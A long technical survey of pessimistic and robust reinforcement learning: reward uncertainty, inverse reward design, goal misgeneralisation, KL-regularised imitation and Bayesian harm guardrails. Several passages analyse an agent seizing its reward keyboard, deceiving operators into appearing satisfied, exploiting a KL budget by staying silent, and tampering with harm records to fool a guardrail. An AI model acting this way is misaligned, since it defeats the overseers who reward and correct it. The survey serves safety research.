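If $P$ stands for the dynamics and $r$ for the reward function, an agent can be pessimistic about either:

$$\max_\pi\min_{P\in\mathcal P}J_{P,r}(\pi)\qquad\text{or}\qquad\max_\pi\min_{r\in\mathcal R}J_{P,r}(\pi)$$

The agent on the left is sure of its goal and considers several accounts of how the world works. The agent on the right knows how the world works and considers several possible goals, which *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls *reward-robust* reinforcement learning.

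Doubt about the goal is mathematically simpler. The dynamics and the policy determine how often the agent visits each state-action pair, and the expected return is each pair's frequency multiplied by its reward, summed over all pairs. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) explains that this makes the worst reward function easy to find for many sets of possible reward functions, including any set described by linear inequalities. The best policy may have to randomise. If one action is worth 1 under goal A and 0 under goal B, and another action is the reverse, either action alone has a worst case of 0, but choosing between them with a fair coin has an expected value of 0.5 under both goals.

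More data about the world does not necessarily reduce uncertainty about the goal. A million extra records can settle how a drug affects the recovery score, but not whether that score is what the doctors care about. These two kinds of uncertainty are easy to confuse, as the uncertainty set that Ni and colleagues derive for BCQ and IQL shows. Formally, all of its epistemic uncertainty is about rewards, but only the rewards of unrecorded actions. It does not cover whether the recorded rewards express the right aim. Ensembles of reward models come closer to capturing uncertainty about the goal, though their members usually learn from the same human judgements.

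### Satisfied operators or pressed keys

Cohen's post about the agent he designed with Hutter gives an example of two goals that fit the same past. An advanced agent runs on a computer in Oxford, where its operators type in its rewards. One hypothesis is that the reward depends on how satisfied the operators are, and the other is that it depends on which keys someone presses on a certain keyboard. During ordinary work the hypotheses predict the same rewards, because satisfied operators press the keys for a high reward. They predict different rewards if the agent takes over the keyboard.

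In Cohen and Hutter's design, each model predicts rewards as well as observations, so a single uncertainty set can contain both hypotheses. The returns might be:

| Plan | Reward follows satisfaction | Reward follows keys | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work normally | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Seize the keyboard | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |

The maximin agent works normally. An agent that averaged over the hypotheses would seize the keyboard once it gave the keys hypothesis a probability above 78%. The maximin agent's restraint depends on normal work having a good worst case. Cohen expects the mentor's demonstrations to ensure this by making all the leading models roughly accurate about ordinary actions.

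The satisfaction hypothesis, which restrains the agent, may make false predictions. If the agent did seize the keyboard and type in high numbers, high rewards would probably follow. The hypothesis is useful because it fits everything before the seizure and predicts low rewards afterwards, much as a twin predicts zero reward after an unprecedented event. But people's satisfaction is also a natural explanation for the rewards, so this hypothesis could start with far more weight than an artificial twin. That may be why Cohen thinks this behaviour needs a much lower $\beta$ than a strong guarantee from the theorem would.

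The agent loses this protection if the satisfaction hypothesis drops out of the set. If the keys hypothesis has a probability of 96% and the satisfaction hypothesis 4%, an agent with $\beta=0.95$ considers only the keys hypothesis. The worst-case value of seizing the keyboard then rises from 0.1 to 1, and the agent seizes it. With $\beta=0.97$, the agent considers both hypotheses and goes on working.

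A typing mistake could be enough to cause this. Suppose the agent can see both the operators and the keyboard, and assigns each hypothesis a probability of 50%. A satisfied operator means to enter 0.9 but enters 0.1, exactly the reward that the keys hypothesis predicts. If the satisfaction hypothesis gave such a mismatch only a 1% chance, its probability falls to just under 1%, and an agent with $\beta=0.99$ discards it. A more qualified hypothesis, that rewards follow the keys only while the operators are free to press them, would remain under consideration after the mistake and still restrain the agent.

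Evidence can't remove the dangerous hypothesis in the same way. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that an agent may conclude that what satisfied people was the sending of the reward itself, and that no observation can refute this. They discuss several possible ways to avoid the problem, including risk aversion, and raise concerns about all of them.

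### Treating the written reward as evidence

Cohen's agent needs a collection of hypotheses that already includes the right ones. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) proposed a way to work out alternative goals from the reward a designer has written. In their example, an engineer builds a robot to cross lawns and dirt paths. Her reward function favours reaching a target quickly and keeping off the grass. She never considers lava, so the function gives it an arbitrary value, and a robot that takes the function literally may drive into the lava.

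Inverse reward design instead treats the written reward, or *proxy*, as evidence about the true one. Let $\phi$ list how many steps a path spends on each kind of terrain, and let the weights $w$ say how much each is worth, so that a path's reward is $w\cdot\phi$. The method assumes that the engineer probably chose a proxy $\tilde w$ that produces good behaviour in the environment she had in mind. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that $w$ is the true reward:

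$$\Pr(w\mid\tilde w)\ \propto\ \Pr(w)\,\frac{e^{\kappa\,w\cdot\phi(\tilde w)}}{\sum_v e^{\kappa\,w\cdot\phi(v)}}$$

Here $\phi(\tilde w)$ is the average count for a robot that follows the proxy in the training environment, $\kappa$ measures how good the engineer is at writing rewards, and the sum covers every proxy $v$ she could have written.

The training environment has no lava, so the lava count is zero for every proxy and the weight on lava has no effect on the fraction. After seeing the proxy, the robot is therefore as uncertain about lava as it was before. It does learn about grass, because different weights on grass would have produced different paths. As a result, the robot is most uncertain about what the engineer had no occasion to consider.

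The robot then needs a cautious planner, because a planner that averages over the possible rewards acts as if their average were the true reward. Suppose each step subtracts 1 and each lava cell is equally likely to add −10, 0 or 10. A six-step route across two lava cells totals −6 on average, and a twelve-step detour totals −12, so an averaging robot crosses the lava. Under the worst of the three rewards, the six-step route totals −26, so a maximin robot takes the detour.

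The route that worst-case planning picks also depends on where the reward scale's zero is set. If the designer measures every route relative to the detour, the detour scores 0 under every candidate reward, and the planner picks another route only if it scores higher than the detour under all of them. Measuring relative to the direct route gives that route the same advantage. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared several reference points. With the starting state as the reference, the robot tends to stay where it is when it is very uncertain. Using the average terrain counts from training as the reference worked best in their tests, which they attribute to the similarity between the training and test maps.

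### Lavaland and its extensions

They tested the method in *Lavaland*, a grid on which lava covered 5% of the test maps but was absent from the training maps. In the simplest version, the robot could identify lava but had no information about its value. Another version modelled reward hacking with two sensors that agreed on all the training terrain but not on lava, which one classified as the target and the other as grass. In both versions, the cautious robot entered lava less often than one that followed the proxy literally. When the sensors disagreed, it headed for a spot that both identified as the target.

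The harder versions gave the robot no lava detector, only 50 numbers describing each cell. When the proxy was a linear function of those numbers, the results were about as good as in the simpler versions. All the methods did much worse when the proxy used a classifier trained to recognise dirt, grass and targets. The robot that followed the proxy literally did worse because the classifier was fairly likely to mistake at least one lava cell for a target. Inverse reward design had to fit a linear reward to behaviour that depended on the classifier's output, which is not a linear function of the 50 numbers, and also work out how uncertain that reward was. The cautious planner also had some advantage because Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had chosen it as the best of several planning methods in a preliminary comparison on the same kinds of task.

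The robot is cautious about all unfamiliar terrain, whether good or bad. It would be as uncertain about the value of a giant pot of gold as about the value of lava, so it would avoid both. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that asking the designer follow-up questions would be the key to solving this problem.

Active inverse reward design, a 2019 extension, puts such questions to a person, who picks which of several reward functions produces the best behaviour in the training environment. It selects questions by the expected information gain from the answers. Liampas (2023), in *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*, notes that this still relies on a single training environment. His version uses questions about successive batches of environments, some with features that earlier batches lacked. Meanwhile, the agent plans cautiously, using either the lowest reward among sampled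 reward functions or their average reward minus a variance penalty.

Liampas reports that his method learned more efficiently and accurately than its predecessors and adapted quickly to new features. He tested it in 12-by-12 grid worlds with a handful of features, so the results are weak evidence about whether people could answer enough questions in a richer world. He also recognises that simple cautious planners are prone to "blindness to success", and suggests using more sophisticated ones.

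### When the right reward teaches the wrong goal

Even a correct reward can leave the intended goal unclear if few training situations distinguish it from other goals. A mouse that always finds cheese in the top-left corner of a maze may learn to go to the corner rather than to the cheese. In *goal misgeneralisation*, an agent remains competent in new situations but behaves as if it were pursuing a proxy goal like this one. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested whether training for minimax regret prevents this. In their study, an adversary chooses training mazes, or *levels*, to maximise the agent's regret, which is how far its return falls short of the best possible. The agent itself does not weigh up different goals.

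They first prove that ordinary training can fail. If returns lie between 0 and 1, and only 1% of training levels distinguish the true goal from the proxy, a policy that always follows the proxy loses at most 0.01 on average. Training to within 0.01 of the best average return therefore doesn't rule this policy out. If 90% of the levels encountered after training distinguish the two goals, and the policy loses more than 0.5 on each of those, its average loss exceeds 0.45.

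A policy whose maximum regret is within 0.01 of the lowest possible can't fail this way. If the agent can see which level it is in, some policy is optimal in every level, so the lowest possible maximum regret is zero. A policy within 0.01 of that loses at most 0.01 on any level, however rare the level was in training, and therefore at most 0.01 on any mixture of levels.

The experiments used three kinds of maze, each with a 13-by-13 grid. Abdel Sadek and colleagues set the share of distinguishing levels at values from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison. Standard training, called *domain randomisation*, draws levels from this fixed mixture. It needed roughly these shares to learn the true goal:

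| Environment | True goal | Proxy goal | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the corner | 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | 1% |
| Keys and chests | Open chests | Collect keys | 10% |

In the last environment, most training levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, so collecting every key was sensible. The distinguishing levels had 10 keys and 3 chests, and a misgeneralising agent wasted time collecting keys it didn't need.

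The regret-based methods differed in how the adversary found levels and measured regret. PLR saves sampled levels with high regret and trains on them again. ACCEL does the same and also makes small changes to the saved levels. Both need the best possible return to calculate regret, which the researchers either calculated exactly by solving each maze or estimated from the highest return the agent had achieved in that maze.

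In the corner mazes, all the regret-based methods learned the true goal when 1% of levels were distinguishing, and some succeeded with fewer. PLR with estimated regret was the least robust overall. ACCEL with exact regret was highly robust in all three environments at every positive share of distinguishing levels tested, down to one level in 100,000. On the dish task, standard training at the lowest shares gave worse results even after 1,500 million steps than most regret-based methods reached in 200 million.

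ACCEL with estimated regret performed worse than standard training on keys and chests. The agent seldom earned a high return by chance in levels with few chests, so the estimate of the best possible return was too low and the adversary overlooked those important levels. Calculating that return exactly removes the problem but requires a solver for every level, which designers of a realistic system are unlikely to have.

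The regret-based methods also failed when the training mixture contained no distinguishing levels and the adversary could not create any. ACCEL succeeded without such levels in the mixture once its changes could move the cheese or alter the numbers of keys and chests. Someone therefore has to let the adversary vary the feature that separates the two goals, even if nobody knows in advance that the feature matters.

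### Why the adversary uses regret

An adversary that simply lowered the agent's return would choose mazes in which walls cut off the cheese. Three policies show the problem:

| Policy | Cheese in corner | Cheese elsewhere | Cheese cut off | Lowest return | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the cheese | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Go to the corner | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Stand still | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

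All three policies have the same worst-case return, so an agent trained to maximize that return has no incentive to learn anything. Every policy has zero regret in the impossible maze, because none could have done better there, so minimizing regret selects the policy that goes to the cheese.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues confirmed this by changing the adversary's objective to low return. For most training mixtures, about 80% of the levels it saved in the corner environment were then impossible to solve, compared with about 18% of ordinary levels with the cheese in the corner. The resulting agents performed badly even on levels where the two goals agreed, probably because they almost never received a reward to learn from.

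Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that minimax regret needs a correct reward in the distinguishing levels. If the designer had mistakenly rewarded reaching the corner, a policy that went there and ignored the cheese would have no regret under that reward, so the adversary would find nothing to correct. Inverse reward design addresses this kind of error, but it was tested on much simpler choices of goal.

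### Too few candidate goals, or too many

Considering several goals protects an agent only if the intended goal, or one close enough to it, is among them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of describing terrain by its colour, as amounts of red, green and blue. Suppose targets are red, dirt is yellow and lava is orange, exactly halfway between red and yellow. Any reward that is linear in the three amounts then gives lava a value halfway between those of targets and dirt. No candidate reward can make dirt acceptable, targets good and lava terrible, so the robot may cross the lava even when it plans for the worst candidate.

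The keyboard agent could fail in the same way. Suppose it had two hypotheses: that reward depends on which keys are pressed, and that it depends on how satisfied the operators look. The agent could deceive the operators into looking satisfied and pressing the right keys. If that plan were worth 0.9 under both hypotheses and normal work were worth 0.8, a maximin agent would choose deception.

Adding more candidate goals makes such omissions less likely but leaves the agent with fewer acceptable actions. If an action has a 90% chance of being acceptable under each goal, independently of the others, the chance that it is acceptable under all of them is about 12% with 20 goals and about 0.003% with 100. If the set contains every reward function with values between −1 and 1, all policies have the same worst case, so maximin can't choose between them.

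A reference point breaks this tie, but it also determines the agent's behaviour. If the agent scores every plan relative to staying still, each other plan is worse than staying still under at least one candidate goal, so the agent doesn't move. That is acceptable for a robot on a lawn but dangerous for a vehicle on a motorway. Minimax regret across the candidates is an alternative, but it would require a common scale for different goals. Otherwise a goal with returns from 0 to 1,000 would largely override one with returns from 0 to 1, even if people cared about the two equally.

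## Pessimism about what a trusted person would do

Even if an agent can't work out what people want, it may be able to learn how a trusted person behaves and stay close to that. Developers of language models do something similar with the KL penalty, which keeps a trained model close to the original predictor of human text, the *base policy*. The penalty makes the model safer only to the extent that the base policy behaves like the people it imitates. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues argue in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (2024) that a capable optimiser can exploit the difference between the base policy and those people, even if the base policy is an ideal learner.

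### Close to the imitator, far from the person

If the base policy takes an action with probability $q$, a policy that always takes that action has a divergence from the base policy of $\ln(1/q)$ *nats*, the unit for natural logarithms. For an action with one chance in 22,000, the divergence is about 10 nats. Any finite limit on this divergence rules out actions that the base policy never takes, whereas a limit on total variation distance would let an optimiser give them some probability. Cohen and colleagues prove that under a total-variation limit, the only actions that become more likely are those that are best for the flawed reward, even if the base policy is the trusted person's own.

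However, training an imitator does not ensure that it rules out what the person would never do. Suppose a doctor never prescribes a fatal dose, but her imitator gives it a probability of 0.5%. Let $\tau$ be the doctor's policy and $\xi$ the imitator, and let $\pi$ be a new policy that simply copies the imitator. Then

$$D(\tau\,\|\,\xi)=\ln\frac{1}{0.995}\approx 0.005,\qquad D(\pi\,\|\,\xi)=0,\qquad D(\pi\,\|\,\tau)=\infty$$

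Training an imitator makes the first divergence small and the KL penalty makes the second small, but neither limits the third. An optimiser that gains from fatal doses can also raise their probability from 0.5% to 5% with a KL divergence of only 0.07 nats.

Even a careful Bayesian imitator can err, because it averages over many hypotheses about the doctor, weighted by their probabilities. In a new situation, hypotheses that fit all her past behaviour can still predict different actions, so the average gives some probability to actions she would never take.

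### A price that more data hardly raises

Cohen and colleagues' main theorem limits how much an optimiser must pay to exploit this. It concerns an idealised imitator that considers every hypothesis a program can express and gives shorter programs more prior probability. Suppose that an unprecedented event $E$ has just happened. For any value $v$ below the best achievable, some policy is worth more than $v$ and has a divergence from the imitator, in bits, of less than

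$$d+K(U)+K(E)+K\big(v\,\xi(h)\big)$$

Here the $K$ of an object is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it, $U$ is the utility function the agent maximises, and $\xi(h)$ is the probability that the imitator gave to the history so far. The constant $d$ accounts for the code that searches over policies. If the total is 100 bits, or about 69 nats, the agent can pursue nearly maximal reward for the rest of its life within that total. Over a million further actions, this averages 0.00007 nats per action.

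The proof resembles the one for the Cohen–Hutter maximin agent, but here the twins make the agent less safe. Each hypothesis about the person has a twin that makes the same predictions until $E$ happens and then predicts that the person will pursue nearly maximal reward. If the twin's program is 100 bits longer, its prior is at least $2^{-100}$ times the original's, and observations before $E$ cannot change that ratio. The imitator therefore gives at least that share of its belief to the reward-maximising policy, so the divergence between the policy and the imitator is at most 100 bits.

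The bound does not depend on how safe the demonstrators were or how long the imitator watched them. More data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that have yet to happen, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens very slowly, with the complexity of the simplest remaining event growing more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. The arrival of step one billion, for example, is new when it happens and takes few bits to describe. Until such an event, the agent can imitate people without using any of its KL budget.

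The theorem shows that such a policy exists, but not that training would find it. The policy is dangerous only if getting nearly maximal reward requires harmful behaviour. Cohen and colleagues assume this is the case for advanced agents that could take control of their own rewards. Nobody can run the idealised imitator, so they looked for the same pattern in a real language model.

### A teacher who stops talking

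They used Mixtral, a language model trained only to predict text, to write both sides of a conversation between a teacher and a student. They then trained the teacher with reinforcement learning, using Mixtral as the base policy. Another model scored how positive the student's replies were, and that score was the teacher's reward. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens (words or parts of words), and the teacher had a KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation. A fixed penalty per token had proved hard to tune, so they designed the network to enforce the budget directly.

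The trained teachers mostly said nothing. An empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns 0.5, and once both sides had been silent for a few turns, Mixtral itself predicted more silence. The teacher therefore spent most of its budget at the start and paid little afterwards. With 20 nats, it also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more rewarded replies into the conversation. GPT-3.5 then compared pairs of transcripts:

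| Comparison | Better teacher | More complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Base policy and 10 nats | Base policy, 84.7% | Base policy, 71.0% |
| Base policy and 20 nats | Base policy, 88.7% | Base policy, 96.0% |
| 10 nats and 20 nats | 10 nats, 82.3% | 10 nats, 85.7% |

Doubling the length of the conversation without raising the budget halved the average divergence per token, but the teacher behaved no more normally. It gave empty replies about as often as before with a budget of 10 nats, and more often with 20. Developers who watch only the divergence per token could miss such changes in behavior, so Cohen and colleagues advise them to consider the total divergence.

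The experiment supports one part of the theory, that an optimiser can easily push an imitator into simple behaviour that people would rarely show. It does not test the claim that reward-maximising policies are simple in general, because silence is simple for other reasons. Cohen and colleagues think it implausible that even one real teacher in 22,000 would keep answering a student with silence, but they did not measure this. Mixtral also learned from many kinds of text, not from a trusted teacher. The results come from one task and six training runs, after the researchers discarded a seventh in which the agent had learned too little.

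Practice has also changed since 2024, when the paper described all leading language models as KL-regularised. *DAPO* (2025), a training system for models that reason at length, omits the KL penalty because such models move far from their starting point anyway. It rewards correct answers to checkable problems, so it relies on the check rather than closeness to people to protect against reward hacking. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) keeps the penalty for stability but periodically replaces the base policy with a recent copy of the trained one. Even if the trained policy stays within 10 nats of its current base policy in each of ten periods, its total divergence from the original imitator isn't limited to 100 nats or any other number.

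### The lowest plausible probability

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, had already designed an imitator without this weakness. It keeps a set of plausible models of the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability, the imitator asks the demonstrator to act.

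Suppose two models of the doctor remain plausible, with equal weight, when a patient arrives with an unfamiliar condition:

| Next step | Model A | Model B | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual treatment | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Lower dose | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Untested combination | 0 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Ask the doctor | | | | 0.20 |

An optimiser tied to the average could always prescribe the untested combination with a divergence of about 3 nats, but one tied to the minimum could not prescribe it under any finite limit on divergence. If model B is correct, the doctor herself still chooses the combination in 10% of the cases in which the agent asks her.

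A model belongs to the set if its probability is at least $\alpha$ times the combined probability of itself and all the models ranked above it. The choice of $\alpha$ is critical. If model B had a probability of 97% and model A 3%, $\alpha=0.05$ would exclude model A and allow the combination, while $\alpha=0.01$ would keep model A and forbid it. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the true model stays in the set forever with probability at least

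$$1-\frac{\alpha}{w}$$

where $w$ is its prior probability. If $w$ is one in a million, a 99% guarantee needs an $\alpha$ of $10^{-8}$.

While the true model is in the set, the minimum $\xi_\alpha$ never exceeds the demonstrator's own probability for any action. Dividing by a smaller number gives a larger ratio, so for every policy $\pi$,

$$D(\pi\,\|\,\xi_\alpha)\ \ge\ D(\pi\,\|\,\tau)$$

A policy within 10 nats of the pessimistic imitator is therefore within 10 nats of the real person, which the ordinary penalty does not ensure. The policy will never do anything the person would never do. Cohen and colleagues describe the change as replacing "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

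The guarantee is weaker for things the person rarely does. A budget of 10 nats is enough to turn a one-in-22,000 mistake into a certainty, even when the policy is tied to the person's true behaviour. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda also bound the chance that an imitator without an optimiser causes a bad event that the demonstrator would rarely cause. For extremely rare events, however, that bound falls only about as fast as a power of the logarithm of the demonstrator's probability of causing them.

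### What asking for help costs

The imitator asks less and less often. If $\theta_t$ is its probability of asking at step $t$ and there are $|A|$ possible actions, then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\theta_t^3\right]\ \le\ \frac{|A|}{\alpha^3}\left(\frac{24}{w}+12\right)$$

The agent may keep asking questions forever even if the cubes of its probabilities of asking have a finite sum. For example, a probability of $1/\sqrt t$ at step $t$ would satisfy the theorem and lead to about 2,000 requests in the first million steps and 63,000 in the first billion.

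The numerical limit is also far too loose to be useful in planning. In a toy example with about half a million models, the imitator learned to send restaurant preferences for a travel agency's three clients, who would leave if the choices clearly didn't fit their tastes. With $\alpha=10^{-14}$, the theorem's limit exceeds $10^{42}$. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps, the imitator asked an average of about 487 times, for roughly 4% of the clients' requests, and no client left. The small number of questions is encouraging, but the true demonstrator was one of the models, as the theorems require. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda acknowledge that this condition is often unrealistic and that they have no general way to estimate $w$, on which the choice of $\alpha$ depends.

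The minimum can be zero for every action. This happens, for example, if one plausible model predicts with certainty that the doctor will choose the usual treatment and another predicts with certainty that she will choose the lower dose. Every policy that must act then has an infinite divergence, so the agent has to be allowed to stop. Cohen and colleagues suggest giving interrupted histories a utility of zero, so that the agent acts whenever it is allowed to. They also suggest having a person ready to take over when it stops.

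Harmless disagreement between models has the same effect as dangerous disagreement. If one model of a writer always predicts "big" and another always predicts "large", the imitator can write neither word. Even slight disagreement adds up in long texts. If the imitator had a 1% chance of asking for help at each word, it would finish a 1,000-word answer without help only about once in 23,000 attempts.

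No one yet knows how to approximate this imitator for a large language model. Cohen and colleagues think an ensemble might be a step towards it, but they are reluctant to recommend one where catastrophe is possible unless there is a strong argument that its members cover all the relevant possibilities. The risk is that every member gives some probability to an action the person would never take.

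The method may also forbid what people most want from an advanced system. Discussing the LessWrong post *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, one reader objected that the plan works only until someone wants an AI to do what they could not do themselves. Another replied that if we can extrapolate from past rewards to a new situation, we can probably extrapolate normal behaviour too. The first answered that rewards extend further, because a person can recognise a cure for malaria without recognising the steps that led to it. Cohen and colleagues partly concede the point, saying they offer a route to "non-catastrophic, decently-superhuman performance" but not to the best possible performance. An optimiser can still choose the best of the things a person might do, but an unfamiliar step towards a cure may get zero probability, just as a dangerous one does.

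### Blocking actions by their worst plausible risk

A safeguard could permit unfamiliar methods if it judged actions by the harm they might cause instead of by whether a person might take them. In their paper on a Bayesian oracle, Bengio and colleagues apply the same kind of pessimism to the probability of harm. Their *guardrail* blocks an agent's proposed action if a cautious estimate of that probability exceeds a threshold.

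They give two ways to find the estimate. The simpler one multiplies each theory's probability by the chance of harm it predicts, and uses the prediction of the theory with the largest product. Suppose theory A has a probability of 90% and predicts a 1% chance of harm, while theory B has a probability of 10% and predicts 50%. The products are 0.009 and 0.05, so the guardrail uses theory B's estimate of 50%. If the threshold is 10%, the guardrail blocks the action, though it would allow it if it used the probability-weighted average of the predictions, which is 5.9%.

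Bengio and colleagues prove that this estimate is eventually at least as high as the true probability of harm, if the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution. They don't show how many observations are enough. An agent's data also don't meet this condition, because its actions affect what it sees next.

For data of any kind, they use a set of plausible theories, formed by the same rule as the pessimistic imitator's set, and take the highest probability of harm in it:

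$$\Pr(\text{harm}\mid\text{true theory})\ \le\ \max_{i\in I_\alpha}\Pr(\text{harm}\mid\text{theory }i)$$

With probability at least $1-\delta$, this holds at every step and for every proposed action if $\alpha$ is smaller than $\delta$ times the true theory's prior. Another bound doesn't require finding the set, but it divides the largest product by $\delta$ times that prior. If $\delta$ and the prior are both 0.01, theory B's product of 0.05 becomes 500, which is useless as a bound because probabilities can't exceed 1.

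The guardrail also has to learn what counts as harm. While the records are accurate, the theories "harm happened" and "someone recorded harm" make identical predictions, so the data give no reason to prefer the first. With a small enough $\alpha$, both probably stay in the set until the records first fail. If the "harm happened" theory counts tampering with the records as harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt. But once a false record goes unnoticed, it counts as evidence against the correct theory.

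### Tests on an exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrails on a bandit with ten arms. Each arm has ten visible features, and a hidden list determines which features add to the reward, so there are 1,024 possible lists. If a reward exceeds a threshold, the bandit explodes and the episode ends, so the agent's pursuit of reward conflicts with its safety. The researchers ran 10,000 episodes of up to 25 steps for each setting.

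The performance of the version that takes the highest estimate in the set depended heavily on $\alpha$. With a very small $\alpha$, it rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With $\alpha$ near 1, it rarely rejected an action and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it performed much like a guardrail that used the average probability of harm, sometimes with less reward and more explosions and sometimes the reverse. A 99% guarantee would require an $\alpha$ below about 0.00001, towards the end of the range where the agent can do very little.

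The experiment therefore shows no clear benefit from the extra caution. But each hidden list came from the same uniform distribution that the guardrails used as their prior, which is the most favourable case for averaging. A test with a wrong prior might show a larger benefit.

Even a guardrail that used the true probability of harm could fail if it allowed too much risk at each step. With a 10% chance of an explosion at each of 25 steps, the chance of at least one is 93%. Bengio and colleagues leave open how to limit excessive caution, how to find the most alarming plausible theory quickly, and how to stop the agent from learning to exploit errors in the risk estimate. Cohen and colleagues found the last of these problems in the KL penalty.

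### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) later proposed a way to make the risk estimator itself trustworthy. They describe a system trained to estimate how probable statements are, given a fixed dataset. Its training never rewards a prediction for what happens after someone uses it, so the system has no direct incentive to understate a danger in order to bring about some result.

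Its guardrail withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm, compared with staying silent, by more than a threshold. If silence carries a 0.1% risk of harm and answering carries a 1% risk, the log-odds rise by 2.3. Because the threshold applies to the increase in risk, the guardrail does not have to block every answer when harm is likely either way.

The main theorem bounds the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor by $C\times R$. At each level of training error, some fraction of possible predictors is dangerous. $R$ is the largest such fraction, and $C$ is the factor by which training could increase it. If $R$ were one in a billion and $C$ were 1,000, the bound would be one in a million. The paper argues that $R$ is small because serious harm would require many coordinated underestimates, and that $C$ is small because training does not reward those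 underestimates. These are arguments about how training behaves, and the theorem does not supply either number.

*Safety from Honesty* measures safety by the probability of harm given the available data, which is the predictor's ideal target, not by the true probability. It excludes harm from honest mistakes due to missing data. The predictor's target averages over theories, so it can be low when only an improbable theory predicts a disaster. In the earlier example, it would be 5.9% even if theory B, which predicts a 50% chance of harm, were true.

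## Optimism for learning and pessimism for safety

An agent that avoids every unfamiliar action never learns which of them are safe. The clinic's pessimistic agent would switch to the new treatment after 278 records with an average of 0.7, but it has only 17. Its uncertainty lowers its estimate of the treatment's value, so it never prescribes the treatment and never adds the records that would reduce that uncertainty.

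An optimist adds the uncertainty term instead of subtracting it, so it prescribes the new treatment at once. If later patients average only 0.4, the treatment's optimistic value falls as records accumulate. After about 120 patients it drops below the usual treatment's optimistic value of 0.65, and the agent switches back, having lost about 24 points. If the new treatment is instead worth 0.7, a pessimist that stays with the usual treatment loses 0.1 per patient, which adds up to the same loss after 240 patients and keeps growing. Optimistic errors tend to be corrected because the agent acts on them and records the results, while pessimistic errors can last forever.

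### A bandit with one unrecorded arm

Ni and colleagues, who developed the penalty-free algorithm NEUBAY, illustrate the trade-off with a two-armed bandit. One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.5 and otherwise nothing, and the dataset contains only pulls of that arm. Each agent then gets 100 pulls. An agent with a large enough uncertainty penalty always pulls the recorded arm, regardless of the other arm's reward. An agent without a penalty, trained on models that disagree about the unrecorded arm, tries that arm briefly and then settles on the better one. This agent earned slightly less reward than the penalised agent when the unrecorded arm was worse, and clearly more when that arm was better.

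To see where the advantage comes from, suppose the unrecorded arm pays with probability 0.9 or 0.1, and both are equally likely. One policy tries it five times and keeps it if it pays at least three times. The expected totals are:

| Policy | Unrecorded arm pays 0.9 | Unrecorded arm pays 0.1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the recorded arm | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Always the unrecorded arm | 90 | 10 | 50 |
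| Try the unrecorded arm, then choose | 90 | 48 | 69 |

Averaging over the models gains nothing if the agent must commit to one arm in advance. The gain comes from adapting during use, and it makes the experiment worthwhile even if the chance of a good arm is only 6%. A maximin agent could adapt too, but it declines the experiment because the worst-case total is 48 with the experiment and 50 without it.

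### Planning with the true model hidden

Behind the adaptive agent is the idea of an *epistemic POMDP*, which Ni and colleagues take from work by Dibya Ghosh and co-authors. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a problem in which the agent can't see the whole state. Here the hidden part is the identity of the true model. The agent maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{M\sim\Pr(M\mid\mathcal D)}\left[J_M(\pi)\right]$$

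where $\Pr(M\mid\mathcal D)$ is the probability of model $M$ given the dataset, and the policy $\pi$ may use everything that has happened since deployment. If $h$ is that history, the agent's beliefs become

$$\Pr(M\mid\mathcal D,h)\ \propto\ \Pr(M\mid\mathcal D)\,\Pr(h\mid M)$$

The best action in a given state can therefore change from day to day. An action can also be worth taking because the agent learns from the result, even if its immediate expected reward is lower. But like a pessimistic agent, this agent can only account for dangers that its models include.

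NEUBAY approximates this scheme with 100 learned dynamics models. It draws one model for each simulated episode and uses it throughout. The policy does not receive the model's identity, so it has to use its memory of earlier steps to choose actions. The long episodes limit overestimation without a penalty.

### Where averaging beats a penalty

Ni and colleagues tested NEUBAY on 33 datasets. It had the best published average on seven, and its lead was statistically significant on three of those. But in each of the four task groups, at least one pessimistic algorithm had a higher overall average. NEUBAY was only 3.5 points behind the best rival on D4RL's simulated walkers, but it averaged 28.8 on the maze tasks, compared with 64.9 for the best rival that also learns a dynamics model.

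The results depended on the data:

| Data | Number of datasets | Datasets on which NEUBAY was among the best |
|---|---|---|
| Low quality | 11 | 5 |
| Medium quality, moderate coverage | 7 | 5 |
| Medium quality, narrow coverage | 15 | 3 |

When Ni and colleagues added an uncertainty penalty to NEUBAY, strong penalties lowered scores on six of the eight low-quality datasets tested. But on data from one mediocre policy for the hopping robot, a penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8. A penalty doesn't always help with narrow data, though. In the mazes, even the smallest penalty cut the average score from 43.2 to 5.0 on the four tasks where NEUBAY scored above zero.

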